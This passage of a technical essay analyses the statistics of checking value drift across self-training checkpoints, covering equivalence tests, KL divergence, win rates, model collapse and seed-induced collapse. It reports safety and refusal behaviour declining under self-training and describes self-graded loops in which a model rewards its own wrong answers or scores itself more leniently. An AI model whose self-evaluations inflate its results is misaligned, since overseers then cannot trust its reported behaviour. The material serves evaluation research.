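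Repeated answers can't make up for a narrow list of prompts, though. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. A team worried about a model's values presumably cares about the wider population.

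Related prompts cause a similar problem. Twenty wordings of each of 50 false claims make 1,000 prompts, but they give less information than 1,000 unrelated claims would. If results for different wordings of the same claim have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of each score grows by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 2.2. Miller reports that on a real reading test with several questions per passage, accounting for such groups tripled the standard error.

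Dropping prompts on which no checkpoint has changed its answer saves money. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip, and show that this doesn't weaken a paired test. Over a long chain it is riskier, because a prompt that was stable for five rounds may start to flip in the fifteenth.

### "No significant difference" and "shown to be equivalent"

In the worked example, 92% of the uncorrected comparisons fail to flag a real 1-point fall. A report might describe each as showing "no significant difference", which is correct but easy to misread as "no difference". A smaller test would miss the fall even more often, so a team could pass more checkpoints by using fewer prompts.

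*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' success rates before and after training in 4,848 separate tests, one for each combination of question and trained model. After correction, 32 of the tests showed a change. According to the paper, the other tests don't prove that the rates stayed the same, because 32 attempts per question at each checkpoint may be too few to detect small changes.

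To support a claim that two checkpoints are equivalent, a team must choose in advance a margin m, the largest change it would call immaterial, and then test whether the data rule out anything bigger. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one against a fall of m or more and one against a rise of m or more. Passing both at the 5% level means that the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −m and +m.

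A statistically significant difference can still be small enough to pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models on puzzles in English and Korean, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. All 12 passed, although four showed a statistically significant difference between the languages, of at most 4.8 points.

Equivalence is much harder to show than the absence of a significant difference. With separate prompts, the 90% interval in our example extends 2.9 points to either side of the measured change, so no result could meet a 2-point margin. With paired prompts it extends about 1.5 points, so the measured change would have to be within about 0.5 points of zero. An unchanged checkpoint would pass only 45% of the time, and raising this to 80% would take about 1,700 paired prompts.

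In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Amogh Singh (2026) checked whether developers meet this standard when they call a compressed model equivalent to the original. None of the 16 claims he audited stated a margin in advance. Singh also found that the scores of two compressed versions of the same model differed by only 0.58 points in one test, even though more than 17% of the answers had changed between right and wrong.

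Singh's tables list how many items are needed for a given margin, but the numbers are somewhat too low for their stated purpose. The formula behind them gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of success, so when the true difference is zero, both succeed only about 60% of the time.

An equivalence test has the same weakness as the threshold τ. Even if it correctly establishes that each of n changes is smaller than the margin m, the total change can be almost nm. With a margin of 2 points and 20 rounds, that again allows a fall of nearly 40 points.

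More data won't close this gap. Suppose the team scores 20,000 paired prompts at every checkpoint, which reduces s to 0.2 points. An ordinary test for a difference, corrected for 20 rounds, would flag a 1-point fall about 98% of the time. The equivalence test with a 2-point margin would pass the same fall more than 99.9% of the time, and a chain that loses a point in every round would pass all 20 equivalence tests about 99% of the time. Each pass is correct, because a 1-point change is smaller than 2 points, but together the passes don't show that checkpoint 20 is equivalent to checkpoint 0.

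The team could instead divide the total change it will accept among the rounds. A limit of 5 points over 20 rounds gives each round a margin of 0.25 points. Testing at that margin would take about 110,000 paired prompts per checkpoint for an unchanged checkpoint to have an 80% chance of passing. Testing checkpoint 20 directly against checkpoint 0 with a 5-point margin would take about 270 prompts at the same correlation, or 1,100 with no correlation. At the same correlation, the per-round test needs about 400 times as many prompts, which is the square of the number of rounds.

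Evaluators can also choose the margin after measuring. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin its data would support, rather than whether the data meet a margin chosen beforehand. For a measured fall of 1 point with 1,000 paired prompts, that margin is about 2.5 points. Adding up the margins from 20 such rounds gives a limit of about 49 points on the total change. If the measured fall from the first checkpoint to the last is 20 points, comparing the two directly would put the limit at about 23 points, even with separate prompts.

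Repetition weakens the guarantee behind each equivalence test as well. At the 5% level, a checkpoint whose change lies just outside the margin will wrongly pass up to 5% of the time. If every round produced such a checkpoint, the chance of at least one wrong pass in 20 rounds would be as high as 64%. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) studies this problem for AI systems that analyse data and receive repeated updates. When every proposed version slightly exceeds the permitted error rate, validation at a fixed confidence level of 95%, or even 99.5%, makes it ever more likely that one will get through. The paper's alternative keeps the risk over the system's whole lifetime below a set level, but it needs more simulated data for later updates. (Drug regulators have long dealt with a similar problem in choosing margins for trials that compare a new treatment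 with an existing one.)

### When the team explains an alarm away

The limit of nτ applies only when every accepted checkpoint has passed its test. Suppose round 8 lowers the correction rate by 6 points and the test flags it, but the team accepts the checkpoint because it considers the fall a tolerable side effect of better mathematics. Checkpoint 8 becomes the baseline for round 9, so the 6 points appear in no later comparison, and round 9 can lose another point and still pass. With k such exceptions, the total change can approach (n − k)τ plus the full size of every excused change.

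Some explanations are easy to check. If the team switched to a new judge in round 8, it can have that judge score the stored answers from checkpoint 7. If the 6-point gap disappears, the new judge caused it. For this reason, the network's guide recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for all the outputs being compared.

Chance is a harder explanation to deal with because it usually accounts for most of the measured fall. With separate prompts and the uncorrected 3.5-point threshold, a steady 1-point fall occasionally triggers an alarm. The measured fall in those rounds averages 4.3 points, of which about 3.3 are measurement error. If the team repeats the test with new prompts, the measured fall will average 1 point, and 92% of the time the repeat will not raise another alarm for a fall. The team then reasonably concludes that the alarm was a fluke and accepts the checkpoint,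 including its real 1-point fall.

Rerunning the round doesn't solve this either. If the team discards checkpoint 8 and trains again from checkpoint 7, the replacement will probably also lose about a point, because the loop itself causes the drift. It would then have the same 92% chance of passing.

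## Measures whose round-by-round changes cannot simply be added

The calculations so far used value scores, whose per-round changes add up exactly to the total change. Many teams also track other measures, such as the KL divergence between a checkpoint and its predecessor, or how often a judge prefers the new model's answers to the old one's. With these, the sum of 20 small readings can be far from the result of comparing the latest checkpoint directly with checkpoint 0.

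### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. If a new checkpoint gives answer y the probability P(y) and an older one gives it Q(y), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)).

KL divergence is the average, over the new checkpoint's answers, of the log of the ratio between the two checkpoints' probabilities for each answer. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) usually differ, and two small divergences in a row can add up to less than the divergence between the first and last checkpoints, so KL divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

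For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change. If one parameter θ controls the answers and a round shifts it by δ, then

KL ≈ ½ I(θ) δ².

Here I(θ) is the Fisher information, the average squared rate at which the log-probability of an answer changes with θ. In the example of the false claims, θ can be the correction rate p if we count only whether an answer corrects the claim. Its Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)), or 6.25 at 80%, so a fall of one point produces about ½ × 6.25 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0003 nats. The readings for twenty such falls sum to 0.005 nats. Comparing checkpoint 20, at 60%, directly with checkpoint 0 gives about 0.10 nats, roughly 20 times as much.

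A language model has billions of parameters, so a round's change has a direction as well as a length. The Fisher information becomes a matrix that defines the length of a step, and a reading of ε nats corresponds to a length of √(2ε). After n rounds of ε nats each, the total depends on how the steps line up:

- If all the steps point the same way, the total length is n√(2ε) and the KL from checkpoint 0 is n²ε.
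- If the steps are all perpendicular to one another, their squared lengths add up, as in Pythagoras' theorem, and the KL is nε.
- If every second step undoes the one before, the KL after an even number of rounds is zero.

With ε = 0.01 and n = 20, steady movement in one direction gives 4 nats and perpendicular steps give 0.2. At 4 nats, checkpoint 20 typically gives its own answers about 55 times the probability that checkpoint 0 gave them. At 0.2 nats the factor is about 1.2. Adding the readings gives 0.2 in both cases, which is right only for perpendicular steps. (Random steps in a space with many dimensions are close to perpendicular, so this is the random walk from earlier in a new unit.)

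Both formulas are exact for Gaussian distributions whose covariance stays fixed while the mean moves. For other distributions they are local approximations, because the Fisher information changes as the distribution shifts. In the example, it drops from 6.25 at 80% to about 4.2 at 60%.

In *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived the largest total KL divergence that two steps between Gaussians can produce when the covariance may change too. For small steps of ε₁ and ε₂, this maximum is about ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂), or 4ε when both steps equal ε, which matches the n²ε rule. Two steps of 0.01 nats each can total up to 0.0428 nats. The rule underestimates the maximum for larger steps, since two steps of 1 nat each can total 8.1 nats rather than 4.

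Outside the Gaussian family the total can be much larger, especially for rare behaviours. Suppose checkpoint 0 does something harmful in one answer out of 60 million, checkpoint 1 in one out of 1,000, and checkpoint 2 in eight out of 1,000. If nothing else changes, the KL for each step is about 0.01 nats, but the KL between checkpoints 2 and 0 is about 0.10 nats.

KL also depends on the unit of text being measured. It adds up exactly over the successive tokens (the word fragments a model writes) of an answer, so an average of 0.01 nats per token becomes 2 nats over a 200-token answer. A limit of "0.01 nats per round" is therefore 200 times looser if it applies per token rather than per 200-token answer.

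Many training methods penalise KL from the model at the start of the round. In a continuing loop, that model changes each round, like the reference model in repeated DPO. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, observed the result over four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a second model that predicts human preferences. When each round continued from the last, the KL from the original model compounded, and later rounds began far from it. In the third and fourth rounds, the average score from a fixed, larger reward model never rose above zero. Restarting every round from the original model was the most robust option. A simulated human supplied the preferences, so this was not pure self-training, but KL accumulates the same way regardless of who labels the data.

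### Total variation distance

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two checkpoints give to any set of answers. If it is 0.07, no behaviour can be more than 7 percentage points more common in one checkpoint than in the other, at least on the prompts the team used to measure it. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from checkpoint 0 to checkpoint 2 is at most the distance from 0 to 1 plus the distance from 1 to 2. Adding the limits for each round therefore gives a valid limit on the total distance.

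A team that has recorded only KL can convert it with Pinsker's inequality:

total variation ≤ √(KL/2).

If the KL divergence between consecutive rounds is 0.01 nats, the total variation distance between them can be up to √0.005, or about 0.07. Adding up these limits gives 0.99 after 14 rounds and more than 1 after 15. Total variation can't exceed 1, so from the 15th round on, the summed limit doesn't rule out any amount of change.

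Pinsker's inequality is reasonably tight for a single round. A KL limit of 0.01 nats allows a correction rate of 80% to fall by about 6 points if nothing else about the answers changes. That is more than the 5.4-point alarm threshold from the previous section, so a KL limit that looks strict can allow a change that a test of the value score would probably flag. Conversely, a round that changes only the model's wording can produce a large KL without changing the correction rate.

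The table shows both measures for Gaussians with a fixed covariance.

| Twenty rounds of 0.01 nats each | KL from checkpoint 0 | Total variation from checkpoint 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All steps in the same direction | 4 nats | 0.84 |
| All steps perpendicular | 0.2 nats | 0.25 |
| Every second step undoes the one before | 0 | 0 |

The per-round readings are the same in all three rows. If a team measured the KL between checkpoints 20 and 0 directly and found 0.2 nats, it could use Pinsker's inequality to conclude that no behaviour's probability had changed by more than 32 percentage points. It could not conclude this from the 20 separate readings.

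### Win rates against the predecessor

For a win rate, a judge sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard way to link such results is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength s and sets the probability that A beats B at

1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

The difference in strength equals the log-odds of winning, log(w/(1 − w)) for a win rate w. If the model holds, log-odds can be added along a chain of checkpoints, but win rates can't. A win rate of 52% corresponds to a difference of log(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08. If every checkpoint beats its predecessor 52% of the time, the difference after 20 rounds is 1.6, and checkpoint 20 should beat checkpoint 0 about 83% of the time. Adding the two-point margins instead would give 90%, and more than 100% after 26 rounds. A single 52% win rate measured over 1,000 contests would not differ significantly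 from 50%.

The 83% depends on the assumption that a single strength per model decides every contest. Preferences can instead be intransitive, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, even if the judge ranks the answers to every prompt consistently. Suppose a test has equal numbers of three kinds of prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Best answer | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 0 |
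| Personal advice | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 0 | Checkpoint 2 |
| Creative writing | Checkpoint 0 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 1 |

Checkpoint 1 beats checkpoint 0 on two thirds of the prompts, and checkpoint 2 beats checkpoint 1 on two thirds. But checkpoint 2 beats checkpoint 0 on only a third, whereas the Bradley–Terry model would predict 80% from the first two results. A team that tested each checkpoint only against its predecessor would have recorded two clear improvements and ended up with a model that usually loses to the original.

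Language models acting as judges are also sometimes inconsistent on a single prompt. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4-Turbo compared the answers of three models at a time. Its preferences were intransitive on 4.0% of prompts when the models clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the figure was above 20% in every case. Part of the cause was position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Neighbouring checkpoints are usually very similar, so they are hard for such judges to compare consistently.

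These inconsistencies mostly averaged out. Among 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no cycle in the overall win rates when the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. Smaller discrepancies remained, so a chained estimate can easily be inaccurate even if intransitivity rarely reverses it. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should have done the same, but it won 72%. In log-odds that is an error of 0.19, more than two rounds' worth of progress in the 52% example.

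A win rate also combines everything the judge likes about an answer. A checkpoint could beat its predecessor 52% of the time while correcting fewer false claims, for instance if the judge prefers agreeable answers.

### A judge or prompt set that changes every round

Even for ordinary value scores, round-by-round changes cannot simply be added if the judge changes, and in loops where the model grades its own answers, the judge changes every round. Suppose a model is tested on 100 prompts that each contain a false claim, and over successive rounds it shifts from firm corrections to hedged ones, such as "some people would disagree". Checkpoint 0 gives 80 firm corrections and 10 hedged ones, checkpoint 1 gives 74 and 16, and checkpoint 2 gives 68 and 22. Each checkpoint accepts the false claim in the other 10 answers.

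The model judges hedging more leniently as its own behaviour changes. Checkpoint 0 counts only firm corrections, checkpoint 1 also counts half of the hedged ones, and checkpoint 2 counts them all.

| Judge | Score of checkpoint 0 | Score of checkpoint 1 | Score of checkpoint 2 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 0 | 80 | 74 | 68 | −12 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 85 | 82 | 79 | −6 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

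If each checkpoint scores only itself, the recorded scores are 80, 82 and 90, an apparent gain of 10 points. The team might notice the problem and have the newest checkpoint score both itself and its predecessor in every round. The changes are then 82 − 85 = −3 in round 1 and 90 − 90 = 0 in round 2. Each change is correct by its own judge's standard, but their sum, −3, isn't the total change under any of the three judges.

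Per-round changes also cannot simply be added if the kind of test prompt changes between rounds. Teams have good reasons to replace prompts, for example because old ones may have leaked into the training data. Drawing the new ones at random from the same large pool adds only sampling error. But if the model writes the prompts itself, the kind of prompt may change as the model does, and each per-round change is then measured on a different kind of question.

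Some training loops already use a moving standard. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes one in which the model answers each problem several times and treats its own most common answer as correct. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. After 846 training steps on science problems, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, gave the final answer 0 to a question about a sugar solution and another about a spinning wheel, even though its reasoning had reached the right result both times. It still received the maximum reward of 1.0 because all of its attempts agreed on 0, so anyone tracking only the reward would have concluded that training was going perfectly.

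Keeping the evaluator separate from the training signal avoids this. Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model in every round but scored all four rounds with the same larger reward model, so they could see when the model's real performance stopped following its training reward.

### When the tracked score rises and other properties decline

Even when a score is fixed and perfectly additive, something it doesn't measure can change. In *Progress or Regress?* (ICLR 2025), Wu, Li and Liu looked for such hidden changes in self-training. They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four benchmarks, covering common-sense questions, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and programming. They first fine-tuned each model on the benchmark's own training answers. In each later round, up to the fifth, the current model wrote 50 answers per problem, and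 the researchers sorted these into correct and incorrect answers and trained the model further. One version used SFT, another DPO, and a third alternated between them.

The tracked score was pass@1, the share of problems a model solves with one attempt. It generally rose over the rounds and levelled off after the fourth or fifth. On GSM8K, SFT raised Llama 2 7B by 12.3 points to 53.9%. Mistral 7B started at 61.8%, and its best round scored 7.1 points higher with SFT, 9.2 with DPO and 11.0 with the alternating loop. Some gains were tiny, such as 0.4 points for Llama 3 8B on programming with SFT.

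Wu and colleagues found that, in the Mistral chains, the variety of the model's answers declined over the rounds in all three loops, among correct and incorrect answers alike. It fell whether they counted distinct phrases, compared meanings or, for mathematics, counted distinct equations.

They also tested the chains trained on GSM8K on algebra problems from MATH. Accuracy fell with SFT and with the alternating loop. It rose with DPO, but the gap between the easiest and hardest problems widened. The researchers conclude that DPO's gains came with losses on harder problems. The wider gap can't establish this, because they measured it as a fraction of accuracy on the easiest problems. If that accuracy rises from 50% to 60% and accuracy on the hardest stays at 10%, the gap grows from 80% to 83% even though accuracy hasn't fallen on either group.

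Another test suggests that the gains came mostly from the model becoming more likely to choose right answers it could already produce. The researchers took the problems that a later checkpoint solved but the model after the initial fine-tuning did not, and gave that earlier model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. The evidence is weaker for the common-sense questions because they are multiple-choice, and random guessing would almost always find the right option within 64 attempts.

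Later work suggests that the loss of variety depends on the training method. *DIVE* (2025) tested a loop designed to preserve diversity. It kept more diversity than plain iteration in every round, and the gap grew over time. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, found that one form of SFT increased variety. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K problems, either with SFT on the model's own shortest correct answers or with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards an answer for being better than the model's other answers to the same problem. The average number of different final answers per problem rose by 0.56 with SFT and fell by 1.30 with GRPO. Much of this difference came from the SFT model making more mistakes, since wrong answers can vary more than right ones. But among correct solutions alone, the wording was still 15% less varied with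 GRPO.

Giving the models more attempts did not reveal the difference. With 32 attempts, the SFT model solved 97.2% of the problems and the GRPO model 96.9%. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which does not depend on how varied its correct solutions are.

Rath and colleagues also compared both models with the starting checkpoint on 100 hard problems from MATH. GRPO beat SFT when the models had one or two attempts, but it was not significantly better than the starting checkpoint, while SFT was about 3 points worse. GRPO's lead over SFT is therefore not evidence that GRPO improved the model.

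There is also evidence that self-training can improve results on harder problems. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 4B for three rounds on small logic puzzles, with the model judging its own answers. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 44.1% over all puzzle sizes, and from 10.3% to 19.7% on the largest puzzles, which were not in the training data. These were the best results from several settings. In another, accuracy fell to 40.4% in the third round. The harder puzzles were also the same type as the training puzzles, whereas the algebra test for Mistral used a different benchmark.

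None of these experiments measured values, but others found the same kind of split in safety behaviour. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracked three models from different families through 500 steps of self-training. The models initially refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests, but their refusal rates fell by about 15 to 20 percentage points within the first 200 steps. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) also reports that safety declined after self-training in every model it tested, and trended downwards as training continued. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), models trained repeatedly on their own outputs became highly compliant with harmful requests, while their scores on GSM8K and an instruction-following test did not fall.

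## Sampling noise in self-training: when it wanders and when it pushes one way

Each self-training round learns from a finite sample of the model's answers, which rarely matches the model's behavior exactly. Suppose checkpoint 0 corrects 80% of false claims, and round 1 trains on 2,000 of its answers to such claims. By chance, 81% of those answers contain a correction. If training reproduces that share, checkpoint 1 corrects 81% of false claims. Round 2 then trains on answers from checkpoint 1, and nothing in them shows that the rate used to be 80%, so the first sampling error remains and round 2 adds another.

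The typical error is √(0.8 × 0.2/2,000), or about 0.9 points per round, which adds up to about 4 points of random drift over 20 rounds. If only 100 of the training answers respond to false claims, the typical error is 4 points in the first round and about 17 points after 20. Measurement error has the same formula, but a larger test wouldn't reduce this error.

### The variance of a chain of estimates

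Xu, He and Cheng's *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* works this out for a very simple model, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. The first model estimates the mean by averaging n real observations, so its estimate has variance 1/n. Round t then draws n_t numbers from a bell curve centred on the current estimate, and their average becomes the new estimate:

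θ̂_(t+1) = θ̂_t + e_t.

The error e_t is the average of n_t independent deviations, each with variance 1, so its own variance is 1/n_t. Errors from different rounds are independent and their variances add up. The T-th estimate therefore has variance

1/n + 1/n_1 + 1/n_2 + … + 1/n_(T−1).

The first term is the original model's error, and the rest comes from self-training. If every round uses n samples, the total is T/n and the estimate follows a random walk. With n = 100, the typical error starts at 0.1 and reaches 1, one standard deviation of the original data, by the 100th estimate.

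If the samples grow fast enough from round to round, the variance stays below a fixed limit however long the chain runs.

| Samples in round t | Samples in round 20 | Variance after 20 rounds | Variance in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | n | 21/n | no limit |
| t × n | 20n | 4.6/n | no limit, but very slow growth |
| t² × n | 400n | 2.6/n | 2.6/n |
| 2^t × n | about 1,000,000n | 2/n | 2/n |

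Growing the sample as any power of the round number t above 1 is enough. Xu, He and Cheng also tested this on US census data about housing, retraining a statistical model for 25 rounds. The quality of the generated data kept falling when every round used the same sample size, and levelled off when the sample grew as t^1.1. Even that schedule requires about 35 times the original sample by round 25.

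A random error can also correct an earlier one. In the bell-curve example with equal samples, the formula of Xu, He and Cheng gives a 35% chance that one round of self-training brings the estimate closer to the truth than the first model's. After 20 rounds the chance is 13%, and no choice of sample sizes can raise it above 50%.

### Biased estimates

A biased estimator is wrong on average about the model before it, so a bias that keeps the same direction produces steady drift.

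Xu, He and Cheng compared two ways of estimating the mean from 200 generated numbers. One averages only the first 100, which is wasteful but unbiased. The other averages all 200 and then adds 1/√200, or about 0.07. Both have a typical error of 0.1 per round, because the second procedure's lower noise offsets its bias. Over 100 rounds, however, the unbiased estimate typically wanders about 1 from its starting point, while the biased one moves about 7 in a fixed direction. A team that recorded only the typical size of each round's change couldn't tell the two apart.

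Larger samples help against bias only if the bias shrinks as they grow. A bias proportional to 1/n_t shrinks so quickly that the schedules that control random error are still sufficient. With a bias proportional to 1/√n_t, as in the comparison above, the samples must grow faster than t². If the bias stays the same regardless of sample size, no schedule keeps the estimate near the truth. (Selecting answers with a judge can introduce a bias of this kind.)

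Even standard estimators can be biased. For example, the usual estimate of the rate of random events, calculated from n waiting times between them, is on average too high by one part in n − 1. If each round estimated the rate from 100 new waiting times generated at the previous round's estimate, the average estimate would rise by 22% over 20 rounds.

### How unbiased noise reduces diversity

Noise can also push one way even when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose the mean is known and each round estimates only the variance, which here stands for diversity. The estimate is right on average, so each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. But a factor of 1.1 followed by one of 0.9 leaves 0.99 of the original variance. With 100 samples per round, a typical chain loses about 1% of its variance each round.

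Xu, He and Cheng prove that the variance in such a chain eventually falls below any given level with a probability approaching 100%. They simulated 10,000 chains with 100 samples per round, all starting from a variance of 1. After 100 rounds the variance had fallen below 0.05 in about 10% of the chains, and after 500 rounds in more than 70%. The average over all possible chains still stays at 1, because the variance grows very large in a few of them. After 500 rounds, the largest variance in the simulation was above 10,000.

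The loss of variance can be very slow. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) showed in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. With 2,000 samples per round, a typical chain would lose only about 1% of its variance in 20 rounds. Suresh and colleagues also re-estimated the mean and found that it stops moving as the variance disappears, because a narrower distribution produces smaller errors. Where it stops is random. Late in such a chain, each model would closely match its predecessor, even if both were far from the original.

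A yes/no behaviour, such as whether a model corrects false claims, also becomes fixed eventually. If each round exactly copies the share of corrections in its sample, the correction rate wanders until it reaches 0% or 100% and stays there, because every later sample contains only one kind of answer. A chain that starts at 80% has an 80% chance of ending at 100% and a 20% chance of ending at 0%. With 2,000 answers per round, reaching either end would take thousands of rounds.

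Rare behaviour can disappear much sooner. Suresh and colleagues derived the probability that a word survives repeated retraining, which depends mainly on how often the word occurred in the original data. Their formula gives a word that occurred once about a 9% chance of surviving 20 rounds. The chance rises to 37% for a word that occurred five times and to nearly 100% for one that occurred 100 times. If an unusual kind of answer behaved like a rare word, a self-training loop could lose it within 20 rounds while every common behaviour stayed much the same.

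### Model collapse and the role of real data

This loss is part of what researchers call model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the term widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They reported that indiscriminate training on generated content causes irreversible defects, in which the rare parts of the original distribution disappear, in language models and two other kinds of generative model.

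Later work showed that collapse depends on replacing the real data. According to Xu, He and Cheng, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that keeping the data from all earlier rounds controls the error in linear regression. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, studied fresh real data in a simplified language model. If a share α of every training set is new human text and each round uses n samples, the average squared error settles at

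R_0 / (1 − (1 − α)²(n − 1)/n),

where R_0 is the error of the first model. For large samples, 10% fresh text limits the squared error to about five times R_0, and 1% limits it to about 50 times. This is mean reversion, with φ equal to 1 − α, because each round keeps that fraction of the previous error.

With a constant sample size, no later model does better on average than the first. If the samples grow without limit and the share of fresh text doesn't fall towards zero, the error vanishes. Bakshi and Chakraborty argue that accumulating old data can't bring this improvement because it adds no new information about the real distribution. The human text would pull a model's values towards those the text expresses, which needn't match how checkpoint 0 behaved.

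### When the same random draws return every round

These theories assume every round draws a fresh random sample. Liu and Han's *Break Step* (September 2026) shows what happens when the software doesn't. They ran self-training loops with eight base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each round, the current model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs. A simple filter for length and repetition kept 2,100 of the texts, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. They measured diversity as the number of different four-word sequences in 800 texts, divided by the total number of such sequences. A score near 1 means the texts rarely repeat each other.

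The loops differed in their seeds. A seed is a number that determines all the random draws a program makes, so the same seed produces the same draws. With vLLM, the widely used software that ran these models, a user who sets one seed for a batch of prompts gives every prompt the same draws at each position in the text. Liu and Han tested four rules, with these scores before training and after three rounds:

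| Seeds | Shared by the whole batch | Repeated every round | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed throughout | yes | yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| One new seed per round | yes | no | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| One per prompt, reused every round | no | yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| One per prompt, new every round | no | no | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

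Diversity collapsed within three rounds only when the draws were both shared and repeated. In that case, seven of the eight models had diversity scores between 0.045 and 0.38 after three rounds. With independent seeds, the same seven stayed at 0.98 or above.

The cause lies in how vLLM picks each token. It draws a random number x for every token in the vocabulary, with an average of 1, and writes the token with the largest ratio of probability to x. A small draw therefore helps a token. Averaged over all possible draws, a token with probability p wins exactly a share p of the time. For one particular draw, the share is

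exp(−x(1 − p)/p).

The following example uses Liu and Han's simplified model of the loop, with illustrative numbers.

1. A token has a 5% probability at a certain position in many texts, and the seed gives it a draw of 0.05 there. It then wins in about 39% of the texts, because they all share that draw.
2. Training on these texts raises the token's probability. If it closes 30% of the gap between 5% and 39%, the new probability is 15%.
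3. In the next round, the same seed gives the token the same draw of 0.05. Starting from 15%, it wins in about 75% of the texts, and training raises its probability to 33%.
4. One round later, it appears in 90% of the texts, and its probability rises to 50%.

With a new draw in the second round, the token would win 15% of the time on average, with no further push. If the seed is repeated, ε in d_t = μ + ε_t is the same every round, so it acts like a drift μ. Most tokens lose share, because at 5% only about one draw in seven is small enough to raise a token's share.

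In the StableLM-2-1.6B loop with a repeated seed, the phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of the 800 texts before training. It appeared in 16 after one round, 577 after two and all 800 after three. None of the prompts contained it. When each round had a new shared seed, the most common phrase in one round was absent from the others.

Using a new shared seed each round removes the fixed push but still produces much larger random steps than independent draws would. Liu and Han calculate that, for a rare token, sharing the draws makes the variance per round about a thousand times what 2,100 independent texts would give, which is roughly the variance from a sample of two texts. In the StableLM-3B loop, one phrase gradually spread to 15% of the texts over eight rounds with new shared seeds. In Minitron-4B, the share of texts containing the most common phrase jumped from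 7% to 30% in a single round.

Changing the seeds afterwards only partly reverses the collapse. When Liu and Han gave every prompt its own seed after three rounds of the collapsed StableLM-2-1.6B loop, the diversity score recovered to 0.82, but 46% of the texts still began with the phrase that had previously filled every text.

A test with independent seeds could also miss the problem while it was growing. In one loop, only 30% of the prompts shared the repeated seed. After three rounds, the dominant phrase appeared in 43% of the texts from those prompts and in none of the texts from the other prompts, although the same model wrote them all. The phrase became common in the other texts only after it made up about 15% of the training data.

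Shared draws like these visibly affect the texts even before any training. When the whole batch used one seed, 6% to 9% of the texts from five of the models began with the same three words as another text, compared with at most 0.3% with separate seeds. A team can remove the effect by giving every prompt its own seed.

The problem probably affects other experiments too. Liu and Han found the same use of seeds in the published code of a peer-reviewed study of model collapse. In one set of training data from that study, three quarters of the entries were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han don't claim to know how much this affected the study's results.

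### What changes with independent seeds

Independent seeds stopped the rapid collapse, but Liu and Han still found slow drift in five of the eight models. They measured perplexity, which shows how poorly another language model (here GPT-2-large) predicts the text. Over three rounds, perplexity rose by roughly 33% to 100%, and the texts became longer.

Liu and Han consider this consistent with the gradual build-up of sampling error. But perplexity rose in all five models, which points to a shared bias as well as random error. One possible source is the penalty on repeated words that they applied when sampling in every round. Training on the resulting texts could teach the model to choose less predictable words each time.

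The drift in StableLM-2-1.6B slowed over five rounds. Its perplexity went from 94 to 116, 132, 145, 149 and 147, which looks more like a pull towards a new level than steady drift. A version of this loop without restarts also levelled off, so the restarts can't be the only explanation.

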